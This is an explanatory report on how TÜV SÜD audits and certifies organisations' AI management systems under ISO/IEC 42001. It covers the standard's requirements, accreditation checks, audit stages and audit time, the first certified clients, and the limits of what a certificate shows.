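# TÜV SÜD's certification of AI management systems to ISO/IEC 42001

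## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and what TÜV SÜD certifies

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification group based in Munich, means that the group's auditors examined how an organisation manages its artificial intelligence and found that it met the international standard. The certificate covers the organisation's AI management system (AIMS), which consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments, controls and reviews by which the organisation governs the AI it builds, supplies or uses. The certificate is valid for three years, provided the organisation passes a shorter surveillance audit each year.

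The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standard jointly. Their joint subcommittee on AI prepared the text, according to the foreword of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). Voting on that draft closed on 1 December 2023, and the standard came out the same month. Adoption is voluntary and open to organisations of any size or type. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text without changes.

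### The requirements in clauses 4 to 10

The requirements start at clause 4, after three clauses of preliminaries and definitions. They have the same clause numbers and titles as those in ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a company already certified to either standard can extend its existing management system to AI.

Clause 4 (context) requires the organisation to determine its role towards its AI systems, such as developer or customer, and to identify the people and bodies with a stake in them. The organisation then sets the scope of the management system, and a certificate covers nothing outside that scope. Clause 5 (leadership) requires top management to set an AI policy and to make someone responsible for conformity with the standard. Clause 6 (planning) deals with risk, and clause 7 (support) deals with resources, competent staff and document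 control.

Clause 8 (operation) requires the organisation to carry out its plans, repeat its assessments at planned intervals and whenever someone proposes a significant change, and control relevant products and services that it buys in. Clause 9 (performance evaluation) covers monitoring, internal audits and periodic reviews by top management. Under Clause 10 (improvement), an organisation that fails to meet a requirement (a nonconformity) must correct the fault, look for the cause, check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere and later judge whether the remedy worked.

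Clause 6 requires two separate assessments. In the AI risk assessment, the organisation identifies risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. It estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, judges how likely they are, and compares the result with criteria set in advance. The AI system impact assessment covers only what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies, and the organisation must use the findings in its risk assessment. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the impact assessment as a duty for systems with high potential impact. The clause has no such threshold, although the accompanying guidance leaves the organisation to define when an assessment is needed.

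### The 38 controls of Annex A

A control is any measure that changes a risk or keeps it in check. Annex A lists 38 of them in nine areas:

| Area | Controls | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Document a policy for developing or using AI |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data an AI system uses |
| Impacts | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
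| Life cycle of the AI system | 9 | Define tests and the criteria for using them |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep use within the intended purposes |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Check that suppliers fit the organisation's approach to AI |

An organisation does not have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A. It chooses the controls it needs to address its risks, checks them against Annex A for omissions, and adds its own where the list is not enough. It then records which controls it applies or leaves out, with reasons, in a statement of applicability. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different sets of controls, and the certificate alone will not show the difference. A customer who cares about a particular control would need to ask for the statement.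 The standard requires the organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so the organisation may be able to refuse.

Most of the controls require the organisation to define, document or establish something, and few specify a result it must achieve. Even the control on data quality leaves the organisation to write the requirements its data must meet.

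### One risk followed through: a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank gives its branch staff a chatbot, built on a supplier's language model, that answers questions about the bank's products. The chatbot sometimes makes things up. A clerk asks about the fee for repaying a mortgage early, gets a wrong figure and passes it on to the customer.

Before assessing this risk, the bank needs criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It might accept an occasional wrong answer about opening hours, but not about fees, interest or loan eligibility. The impact assessment then covers the consequences for the customer, who may lose money by relying on the false figure. It also has to cover foreseeable misuse, such as a clerk pasting the chatbot's answer into a letter without checking it.

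In the risk assessment, the bank combines these consequences with their likelihood. Suppose that in a pilot, 6 out of 100 questions about fees got a wrong answer. That is unacceptable under the bank's criteria, so the bank puts the risk at the top of its list for treatment.

The bank now picks its controls, and several from Annex A fit:

- For verification and validation (A.6.2.4), it writes a set of test questions about fees and sets a maximum error rate, say 2 per cent, that the chatbot must meet before release.
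- For information to users (A.8.2), it tells staff that they are dealing with an AI system, where the system tends to fail and when to override it.
- For responsible use (A.9.3), it has a second employee check any fee that goes out in writing, with authority to overrule the chatbot.
- For suppliers (A.10.3), it sets up a process for requiring corrective action if the language model does not perform as intended.

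These choices go into the statement of applicability. The designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

After launch, the bank checks a sample of logged answers every month. If the bank changed its prices in spring and nobody updated the chatbot's source documents, the error rate on fees might climb to 5 per cent. The treatment would no longer be working, so clause 8 would require the bank to review it and update the plan. The bank might block questions about fees until the documents are current. If staff skipped the monthly check that the bank's own procedure requires, an auditor could record a nonconformity, and the bank would have to find out why it happened.

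Finally, top management considers the monitoring results in the management review, along with trends in nonconformities and audit findings, and must decide on improvements and any changes to the management system. In this case, it might require the department that sets prices to update the chatbot's documents on the same day. An auditor can ask for records from each stage, from the risk criteria to the minutes of the review.

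### No pass mark for the model

The bank in the example chose the 2 per cent figure itself. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no maximum error rate, no minimum accuracy and no safety test that a model must pass. Another bank could choose 5 per cent and still conform, provided the figure followed from its risk criteria and its managers had accepted the remaining risk. However, the organisation must commit to meeting applicable requirements, including legal ones, and its risk assessment method must be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results. An auditor can also object to criteria that ignore the organisation's own policy.

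The guidance in Annex B illustrates the point with the F1 score, a common measure for systems that sort cases into classes. It combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the system catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 90 per cent of the payments flagged by a fraud-detection system are fraudulent and the system catches 60 per cent of all fraud, its F1 score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.72. The organisation decides whether that is good enough. Under the guidance, it may choose F1 after weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed cases, and then set the score it expects the system to reach.

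The organisation also largely decides what to do when a system misses its target. Under the guidance, it should reconsider or manage the shortfall, taking into account the intended use, the performance requirements and the effects on people. It could withdraw the system or, it seems, relax the target and document its reasons.

Dhiman makes the same distinction when comparing the standard with the EU AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes, while context, contract or law has to define what counts as an unacceptable risk. Certificates can blur this distinction because their scope often names products. Suprema, a maker of access-control equipment, obtained certification from an accredited body in 2026, with a scope that covered the AI in its BioStation and BioEntry series and its BioStar platform. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*,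 pointed out that the standard covers the company's governance of AI, not the performance of any single product. People disagree about how much good governance reveals about the safety of the AI itself.

TÜV SÜD sells a different service to manufacturers who want an AI product assessed. In a release on the EU AI Act, it offers a voluntary certificate confirming that the tested product meets some or all of the Act's general technical requirements. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 does not include an assessment of a particular AI system.

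### Who checks whom

ISO and IEC write the standard but do not certify anyone. A certification body, here a company of the TÜV SÜD group, conducts the audit and issues the certificate. An accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany or ANAB in the United States, checks whether the certification body is competent. *The first internationally recognized AI management system*, a page by DQS, another certification body, explains that ANAB does this using ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added AI-specific requirements for these bodies.

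So an accreditation body accredits TÜV SÜD, and TÜV SÜD certifies the bank. Companies' announcements make the two words easy to confuse. When TÜV NORD reported that it had achieved "ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation" from the Dutch accreditation body RvA, it meant that it could certify other organisations under RvA's supervision. The accreditation did not cover how TÜV NORD manages its own AI. Accreditation also applies to a particular company for a particular standard, so it needs checking even when the company's name is well known.

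### TÜV SÜD and the other TÜV companies

TÜV SÜD began in 1866 as an association for inspecting steam boilers. It now tests, inspects and certifies products, plants and management systems in about 50 countries. Its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, gives revenue of €3.64 billion for 2025 and 30,526 employees at year-end. The report also shows that a special committee of the supervisory board met five times in 2025 over the 2019 dam collapse in Brazil. A TÜV SÜD subsidiary had attested that the dam was stable the year before it collapsed.

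Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is a small and recent part of TÜV SÜD's business. Its *ISO 42001* listing on Siemens's online marketplace offers both advisory services and certification, so a buyer should check which of the two a quotation covers. The group continues to issue certificates. Its *TÜV南德授予中能联建ISO/IEC 42001人工智能管理体系认证证书* (2026), a Chinese-language release dated 5 November, announces one for an energy company in Guangdong.

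TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, German for technical inspection association, and several unrelated businesses use the name. TÜV NORD, based in Hannover, files its own group accounts and had revenue of €1.69 billion in 2024, according to its *Konzernabschluss, Konzernlagebericht und Bestätigungsvermerk*. TÜV Rheinland, based in Cologne, had 28,550 employees at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Results*. TÜV AUSTRIA is a third separate company. All three compete with TÜV SÜD to certify AI management systems. TÜV AUSTRIA's *AI management certification* page, for example, advertises certificates from its subsidiary TÜV AUSTRIA CERT GmbH.

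Some foreign subsidiaries add to the confusion by dropping the second half of the group's name. TUV USA, which offers certification on its page *ISO 42001*, belongs to TÜV NORD. So does TUV India, which certified the Indian IT company Infosys in one of the earliest cases to attract publicity. Infosys (2024) announced the certificate on 7 May 2024 and described TUV India as "part of TÜV Nord Group", so Infosys is not a TÜV SÜD client for this standard. In such cases, readers can check the issuing company's full legal name on the certificate.

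## Checking the accreditation behind a TÜV SÜD certificate

The TÜV SÜD name on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show whether anyone has checked the auditors behind it, because an accreditation belongs to one company and covers only certain standards. To find out, a reader can identify the company that issued the certificate, see which accreditation body's mark it bears, check that the accreditation lists ISO/IEC 42001, and compare the dates of the certificate and the accreditation.

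As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether TÜV SÜD's companies in Germany, India and the United States are accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. The German documents predate the standard, and the Indian and American ones concern other activities.

### The four checks

A check starts with the certification body's full legal name and address. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certificate to show both, along with the scope, its effective and expiry dates, and an identification code. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also give the version of the statement of applicability and make clear that it does not authorise the client to label products, processes or services. NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces both sets of requirements in its April 2026 checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

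The issuer is probably TÜV SÜD Management Service GmbH in Munich, TÜV SÜD South Asia Pvt. Ltd. in Pune or TÜV SÜD America Inc. in Massachusetts. A certificate for a Chinese client, like the one TÜV SÜD announced in November 2026, may come from another company.

The reader can next check the certificate for an accreditation body's mark. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows the mark but does not require it, so if there is none, the reader can ask the issuer why. Some certificates cite ISO/IEC 17021-1 instead, but the certification body writes that citation itself, and an unaccredited company could do the same.

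The next step is to look up the accreditation in the accreditation body's register and read its scope. For example, IAS (2026), an American accreditation body, lists separate entries for information security, IT service management and AI management systems in its scope for the certification body GMSQuest. The AI entry gives ISO/IEC 42001:2023 as the standard GMSQuest may certify to, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 as the standard GMSQuest itself must meet.

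The last step is to compare the date of the accreditation with the date of the certification decision. For example, the Italian certification body ACM Cert issued *Certificato N. IT26-08316* (2026) to the consultancy EY Advisory. The certificate cites ISO/IEC 17021-1, dates the decision to 20 April 2026 and identifies the statement of applicability as the version of 31 January 2026, but these details don't show that ACM Cert was accredited for AI management systems. The evidence for that is in *Delibera del Comitato Settoriale di Accreditamento Certificazione e Ispezione* (2026), a list of decisions by Accredia, Italy's accreditation body. Accredia extended ACM Cert's accreditation to ISO/IEC 42001 on 28 January 2026, nearly twelve weeks before the certification decision. A certification decision in December 2025 would have come before Accredia approved ACM Cert for this standard.

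A reader can also ask the certification body directly. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, although in exceptional cases a client can have some details withheld, for example for security reasons.

### What the records show for TÜV SÜD

In Germany, DAkkS's *Annex to the Partial Accreditation Certificate D-ZM-14143-01-03* (2023) sets out what TÜV SÜD Management Service GmbH may certify in IT. It lists ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, with two German add-ons for car prototypes and energy networks, and ISO/IEC 20000-1 for IT service management. DAkkS issued the annex on 25 August 2023, more than three months before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, so it could not have listed the AI standard.

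The annex belongs to a parent certificate. DAkkS's *Anlage zur Akkreditierungsurkunde D-ZM-14143-01-00* (2022) lists that certificate's five parts by number. Both documents refer readers to the DAkkS online directory for the current status. A search there for D-ZM-14143-01 should show any later extension. An entry for AI would probably be in the third part, with the other IT standards, or in a new part.

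Even if a current DAkkS entry for TÜV SÜD did not list ISO/IEC 42001, the company could still be accredited for the standard by a body outside Germany. TÜV NORD, also a German company, is accredited for it by both UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands. The check therefore starts with the accreditation mark on the certificate, which shows which body's register to search.

In India, NABCB (2023) lists TÜV SÜD South Asia as accredited to verify greenhouse gas statements from March 2022 to March 2025. The group also has NABCB accreditation to inspect lifts, according to TÜV SÜD's *Independent Third Party Lift Inspections tailored for India*. Neither accreditation covers AI management systems.

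NABCB offers accreditation in that field, and NABCB (2026) sets out the criteria for certification bodies seeking it. APAC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA) Certificate* (2025) has covered NABCB's work on AI management systems since 12 August 2025. APAC is an association of accreditation bodies in Asia and the Pacific, and signatories to its arrangement accept one another's accreditations. If TÜV SÜD South Asia has NABCB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, that accreditation should therefore be recognised outside India too.

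TÜV SÜD America announced in 2022 that ANAB had accredited it for audits to ISO/IEC 27001. That accreditation does not extend to ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page describes a separate programme that certification bodies must apply for separately.

Anyone relying on a TÜV SÜD certificate should ask the TÜV SÜD company that issued it for its accreditation certificate and the current annex listing ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has these documents should be able to send them the same day. If it does not have them, there is only TÜV SÜD's own word that its auditors are competent to judge an AI management system. The certificate could still rest on a careful audit, but no accreditation body would have checked that competence.

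### Competitors with dated accreditations

Several of TÜV SÜD's competitors have made their accreditation easy to check. BSI, the British standards and certification company, for example, announced an accreditation from RvA a year after the standard came out (BSI, 2024). It later announced one from UKAS, which UKAS described as its first for AI management systems (BSI, 2025), and a third from ANAB (BSI, 2026).

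SGS (*New ANSI ANAB Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001*, 2025), DEKRA (2025) and DQS say that ANAB has also accredited them. In Japan, the accreditation body ISMS-AC accredited the local companies of SGS and TÜV Rheinland, according to its affiliate JIPDEC (*ISMS-ACが国内の認証機関に対して初のAIMS認定*, 2026). Bureau Veritas lists an accreditation from Accredia on its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* page.

| Certification body | Accreditation body | Date made public |
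|---|---|---|
| BSI | RvA (Netherlands) | 9 December 2024 |
| SGS | ANAB (United States) | 29 April 2025 |
| DEKRA Certification, Inc. | ANAB | 4 November 2025 |
| BSI | UKAS (United Kingdom) | 17 November 2025 |
| SGS Japan and TÜV Rheinland Japan | ISMS-AC (Japan) | 14 January 2026 |
| TÜV NORD | UKAS and RvA | 30 January 2026 |
| DQS | ANAB | 26 February 2026 |
| BSI | ANAB | 10 March 2026 |
| Bureau Veritas | Accredia (Italy) | 13 July 2026 |

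These are the dates of press releases, a news item and, for TÜV NORD, a handover ceremony, so the accreditations themselves may be slightly older. The register has the exact dates. As with TÜV SÜD, the exact company name matters. The Japanese accreditation, for instance, covers TÜV Rheinland's company in Yokohama, not its parent in Cologne.

A buyer who needs an accredited certificate can check these companies' announcements before signing a contract, though the announcements do not show that the companies audit better than TÜV SÜD.

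### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds on competence

BSI's first accreditation and SGS's came before the standard for auditing AI management systems, *ISO/IEC 42006*, was finished. The German standards institute's catalogue dates its first edition to July 2025 (DIN, 2025). Until then, accreditation bodies had only the general ISO/IEC 17021-1 and any criteria they added themselves. ISMS-AC used the new standard for its two Japanese decisions. Europe has not yet formally adopted it, though DIN published a draft European edition in July 2026 (DIN, 2026).

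ISO/IEC 17021-1 mostly leaves it to the certification body to decide what its auditors need to know. ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum figures. According to NABCB's checklist, each auditor needs:

- an education equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work connected with AI
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
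- at least ten days of auditing, or three full audits of management systems, within the past five years

Reviewers of the audit report must meet the same criteria. The person who approves the certificate can be more of a generalist, provided someone else has reviewed the report.

An auditor could meet the requirement of one year of AI-related work without ever having built or tested a language model. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the audit team as a whole to know all the controls in Annex A, machine learning methods, how to assess data quality and bias, and the laws that apply to AI. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

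The team's expertise must also suit the client. For the bank with the chatbot, the certification body would need people who know language processing and people who know retail banking. A team that had only audited camera systems in factories would not be suitable.

The rules for team leaders are looser for now. A leader should have taken part in at least three audits to ISO/IEC 42001 under an experienced colleague, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits can count instead. Someone leading an audit in 2026 may therefore have qualified through information security audits alone. A client can ask TÜV SÜD who will lead the audit and how many AI management systems that person has audited.

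### Who pays and who advises

The client chooses and pays the certification body, which gives that body a reason to keep the client happy, especially when competitors offer the same certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not forbid this arrangement, but it requires the certification body to treat its income as a possible threat to impartiality and to show that commercial pressure does not affect its decisions.

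The rules on advice are stricter, because an auditor who helped to design a management system would be auditing its own work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certification body, and any company it controls, from offering any consultancy on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 applies this to AI by barring the certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. The certification body also may not act as a client's external data protection officer, recommend a specific solution for an AI system, or carry out the client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments".

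The certification body can still teach public courses, as long as the content is generic, and it can review a client beforehand to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready for an audit. An auditor could point out that the bank's monthly checks on the chatbot leave room for improvement, but telling the bank which monitoring software to buy would break the rule.

TÜV SÜD's listing on the Siemens marketplace is titled "ISO 42001: AI Management, Advisory & Certification". According to the listing, a client, Unique AG, "implemented ISO 42001 with TÜV SÜD", which could describe advice, an audit or both. The listing does not prove that TÜV SÜD has broken any rule, because "Advisory" might mean training or a readiness check, or one TÜV SÜD company might advise some clients while another certifies different ones.

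The title is still awkward because ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies from marketing their work as linked with a management system consultancy's, and a joint offer under one brand comes close to that. The standard also treats advice from a related company as a significant threat to impartiality. The recognised remedy is to wait at least two years after the advice ends before certifying the client. For example, if a TÜV SÜD sister company helped a client set up its AI management system in spring 2026, the group's certification body should normally not certify the client before spring 2028.

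How TÜV SÜD separates advice from certification for ISO/IEC 42001 is unconfirmed. A buyer can start by reading its impartiality policy, which certification bodies have to publish. The buyer should also ask which legal entity would give the advice and which would issue the certificate. Someone shown a certificate can ask the certified organization whether any TÜV SÜD company advised it in the two years before the audit.

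TÜV SÜD's independence has been questioned before. In January 2019, a dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. A TÜV SÜD subsidiary working for the mine's owner, Vale, had declared the dam stable. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse. The case is not direct evidence about the group's audits of AI management systems, because the declaration was an engineering assessment of a structure, but in both kinds of work the client pays for the assessment.

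## How the audit runs and what the first clients' certificates cover

TÜV SÜD audits an organisation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification in two stages, first its documents and then its practice. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. Certified organisations then have yearly surveillance audits.

All certification bodies that work to ISO/IEC 17021-1 follow these steps, which NABCB's checklist sets out in detail. TÜV SÜD's own public description gives little detail. Its listing on the Siemens marketplace promotes benefits such as lower insurance premiums but does not explain the audit. Most of what is known about the group's practice comes from one client, Unique AG of Zurich.

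### Application and scope

The applicant tells the certification body what it wants certified, where it operates, which processes it has outsourced and whether a consultant helped set up the management system. The certification body checks that it has people who can audit the applicant's kind of AI. It can decline the application but must give reasons.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, the client must also declare anything it will not show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body concludes it cannot audit properly without this material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access.

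The biggest risk at this step is a scope that leaves out the AI that matters most. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that a single department can seek certification. A scope can also be limited to certain products. DNV, a Norwegian certification body, issued the phone maker HONOR a certificate for five applications on its MagicOS operating system.

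The bank with the branch chatbot might also use an AI model to decide on loans. If it sought certification for the chatbot alone, the certificate would give a loan applicant no assurance about the loan model. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The bank therefore could not exclude the chatbot's answers about fees, but the rule does not appear to require it to include the loan model.

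### The optional gap analysis

Before the audit, many clients compare their current practice with the standard. DNV sells this comparison as a preliminary review, so that clients can correct nonconformities before the formal process starts. The Swiss arm of the accounting firm KPMG, also a certification body, schedules a "pre-audit" at the start of the first year, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026).

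A gap analysis does not count towards certification, and ISO/IEC 42006 does not let a certification body use it to justify a shorter audit. A certification body's reviewer would break the ban on advice by telling the client how to close the gaps, but a consultant or software supplier can give that advice.

### Stage 1: documents and readiness

In stage 1, the auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the other documents the standard requires to understand how the management system is designed and whether the client is ready for stage 2. DQS's *ISO 42001 Certification* lists what should exist by then, including at least one completed internal audit and management review.

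The auditors report in writing and point out anything that could become a nonconformity in stage 2. The certification body reviews the report before going ahead, and it can postpone or cancel stage 2 if the client is not ready.

At the bank, the auditors would see the 2 per cent limit on wrong answers about fees and the procedure for monthly checks. They might notice that the impact assessment had overlooked customers who rely on a wrong fee. They would not yet know whether anyone carried out the checks. A company can produce tidy documents from templates, so passing stage 1 is weak evidence of good practice.

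### Stage 2: what people actually do

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the organisation follows its own policies and procedures, and whether the management system achieves its objectives. They interview staff, watch them work and examine records. KPMG says its auditors also look in the technical environment to check that controls are operating. An auditor at the bank might ask a clerk how they handle a doubtful fee, then look for the second employee's approval on letters to customers.

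Auditors see only a sample, and they have to tell the client so at the closing meeting and in the report. Suppose the bank's staff skipped two of the last twelve monthly checks and the auditor picks three months at random. The chance of missing both gaps is:

(10/12) × (9/11) × (8/10) = 0.55

With six months instead of three, the chance falls to 0.23. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but sets no sample size.

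A new company may have few records to sample. The AIQI Consortium thinks a business may be able to get certified even before it is fully operational, if it can show that its policies, procedures and governance are in place, but such a certificate would be based largely on plans.

Auditors can do part of the work remotely. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body must first analyse the risks of doing so, and the audit report must clearly show which work was done remotely.

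### Nonconformities and the decision

An auditor who finds a nonconformity records the requirement and the evidence. The auditor may not downgrade the nonconformity to an "opportunity for improvement" or suggest a cause or a solution, because Clause 10 leaves the client to find both.

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. If the bank missed one monthly check, the nonconformity would probably be minor, but if it had never done any, it would probably be major. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the client's plan for correcting it.

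A company can therefore receive its certificate while some known nonconformities are still uncorrected. The certificate does not list them, and the certification body needs the company's written consent to disclose the findings. A customer who wants to know about them should ask the company.

The person or committee that decides on certification must not have carried out the audit. TÜV NORD, for example, advertises an independent "four-eyes" decision. This protects against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client. It helps less when the auditors missed something, because the decision is based on the evidence they collected.

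### Surveillance and renewal

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. After that, at least one must take place every calendar year except the renewal year. A surveillance audit need not cover the whole management system, but it always covers internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. If the audit finds nothing serious, the lead auditor's positive conclusion keeps the certificate valid without a separate decision.

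The bank's supplier might replace the language model a month after the auditors leave. The bank must promptly report changes that could affect its management system's ability to meet the standard, but it might not think a new model version qualifies. Until the next audit, the main safeguard would be the bank's duty to repeat its assessments under clause 8.

Outsiders can also complain to the certification body about a certified client, and the body can respond by auditing the client at short notice or unannounced. If a client refuses surveillance audits or seriously fails to meet the requirements, the certification body must suspend the certificate, which is then temporarily invalid. If the client does not resolve the problem in time, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

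The renewal audit covers all the requirements again and looks back over the whole three years. The client has to correct any major nonconformity before the certificate expires. If it misses the date, the certification body can restore the certificate within six months once the outstanding work is complete. After six months, the client needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

### How many days an audit should take

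ISO/IEC 42006 bases audit time on the number of people whose work falls under the AI management system and on the organisation's role. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from an American accounting firm, reproduces these figures in auditor days:

| People in scope | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
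| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

An auditor day is one auditor working for one day, so two auditors can supply ten auditor days in a five-day week. The headcount includes contractors and is measured in full-time equivalents, so twenty people who each spend half their time on AI count as ten.

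In this table, a producer is responsible for the full life cycle of products or services that use AI, from design to deployment. An organisation with several roles can use the last column or, according to Sensiba, the figure for its most demanding role. A buyer can work out the expected time and ask for an explanation if TÜV SÜD quotes much less. Understating the headcount would make the audit cheaper but leave the auditors less time to find problems.

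### Unique AG's route to certification

Unique, which sells AI software to banks, insurers and other financial companies, describes its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as the first that TÜV SÜD issued in Europe. Other certification bodies had issued certificates to the standard earlier. For example, Xayn (2024), a legal AI company in Berlin, announced in December 2024 that SGS had certified it.

Unique had held ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates since June 2023, according to its *ISO Certifications*. It also had a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses how a company's security and related controls worked over a period of time. Unique extended its existing information security management system to cover AI risks such as hallucinations and bias.

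For the gap analysis, Unique used software from trail-ml, which sells AI governance tools, to compare its existing processes with the standard's requirements. Unique also used the software to draft its AI policy, assess risks and impacts, keep a register of its AI systems and export reports for the audit.

Unique says it took about three months to get from gap analysis to certificate, and acknowledges that it already had many things in place. The dates suggest it took slightly longer, because the statement of applicability is dated 14 November 2024, 16 weeks before the certificate, and a company would normally do its gap analysis before writing that statement. A company with no certified management system should allow more time, since it may also have to set up regular reviews and formal risk management.

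The AI policy came into force on 25 November 2024, according to Unique (2024), so the auditors could examine at most about three months of practice under it. That was enough to show that the new procedures existed and that people had begun to use them, but not to show how well they would work over a year or more.

The audit took one week, partly on site and partly remote. Unique calls it "intense" but constructive, and does not say how many nonconformities the auditors found. In its announcement, Unique calls the project a pilot with TÜV SÜD and trail-ml and thanks both for their "expertise and guidance". A prospective client might ask what guidance TÜV SÜD gave, since certification bodies are not allowed to advise the companies they certify.

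If 50 of Unique's staff were in scope, a week was long enough only with at least two auditors. The actual number of staff in scope is unconfirmed. Unique develops and deploys its own AI products, so it fits the definition of a producer, for which the table requires 10 auditor days at that size. Two auditors could supply 10 days in a working week, but one could supply only 5. If Unique also counted as a user of AI, the figure for several roles would be 13 days, which would take three auditors.

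The size of TÜV SÜD's audit team is unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether a week was long enough. Either way, TÜV SÜD did not break the audit-time rules, because ISO (2025) published them four months after Unique received its certificate.

### Unique's certificate, line by line

TÜV SÜD's *Certificate* (2025) for Unique contains these details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | TÜV SÜD South Asia Private Limited, Mumbai |
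| Client | Unique AG, Stockerstr. 34, Zurich |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
| Certificate number | 99 420 00001 |
| Validity | 7 March 2025 to 6 March 2028, subject to annual audits |
| Statement of applicability | Version 1.0, 14 November 2024 |
| Scope | Development and deployment of software as a service for financial services clients, based on pre-trained foundation models |

TÜV SÜD's company in India, not the one in Munich, issued this Swiss client's certificate. The text cites ISO/IEC 17021-1 but names no accreditation body, so a reader still has to check the accreditation. The certificate also does not show who carried out the audit or where they were based.

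The certificate number ends in 00001, which suggests that this was the first certificate in its series and fits Unique's account. Readers can check whether the certificate is still valid by entering the number without spaces on TÜV SÜD's website or scanning the QR code.

Unique's first surveillance audit was due by early March 2026, and another is due in 2027. A copy of the 2025 certificate can't show whether Unique passed either audit, so the online status is worth checking.

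Version 1.0 of Unique's statement of applicability is two years old, and Unique may have changed its controls since, so a client should ask for the current version.

Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models that other companies can build on. According to the certificate, Unique either uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service or works with a model that the client provides, such as a Mistral model running on the client's own premises. Unique's AI policy likewise states that the company does not host or train generative models.

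The certificate therefore covers how Unique builds and deploys its software, but not how OpenAI or Mistral trained the models it uses. If one of those models had picked up a bias from its training data, Unique would have to manage the risk in its own product, for instance by testing the answers. TÜV SÜD's auditors would have had no reason to examine how the supplier chose the data.

The wording could also go out of date. If Unique began offering another supplier's model through a different cloud service, the model would match neither of the two sources, and Unique would probably need to have the scope extended. The scope does not mention AI that Unique's staff use for internal work, such as recruitment. The certificate lists only the Zurich address, so a client that deals with another office should ask whether the certificate covers it.

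### Other clients

中能联建 (Zhongneng Lianjian), the energy company in Guangdong, is the other confirmed client. TÜV SÜD announced the certificate from Guangzhou on 5 November 2026. The issuing company and the scope are unconfirmed. The certificate might cover AI that helps run energy equipment, or only an office assistant, and a business partner would need to see it to find out.

In October 2024, TÜV SÜD certified the Austrian logistics start-up Digicust under IEEE CertifAIEd, a scheme that assesses the ethics of existing AI systems, according to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024). This scheme is separate from ISO/IEC 42001, so the certificate does not make Digicust an ISO/IEC 42001 client.

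TÜV SÜD may well have issued many more certificates to the standard. Some clients do not publicise their certificates, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not require a certification body to publish a list of all its clients, so the total is unknown.

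## Whether the certificate says anything about the safety of the AI

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from TÜV SÜD does not show that any particular AI system is safe, or that its holder complies with the EU AI Act. Certification may make safety more likely, because an organisation that has to look for faults in its AI should find and fix more of them. The best evidence for this comes from workplace safety, not AI, and it is mixed.

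### An audit of the organisation, not the product

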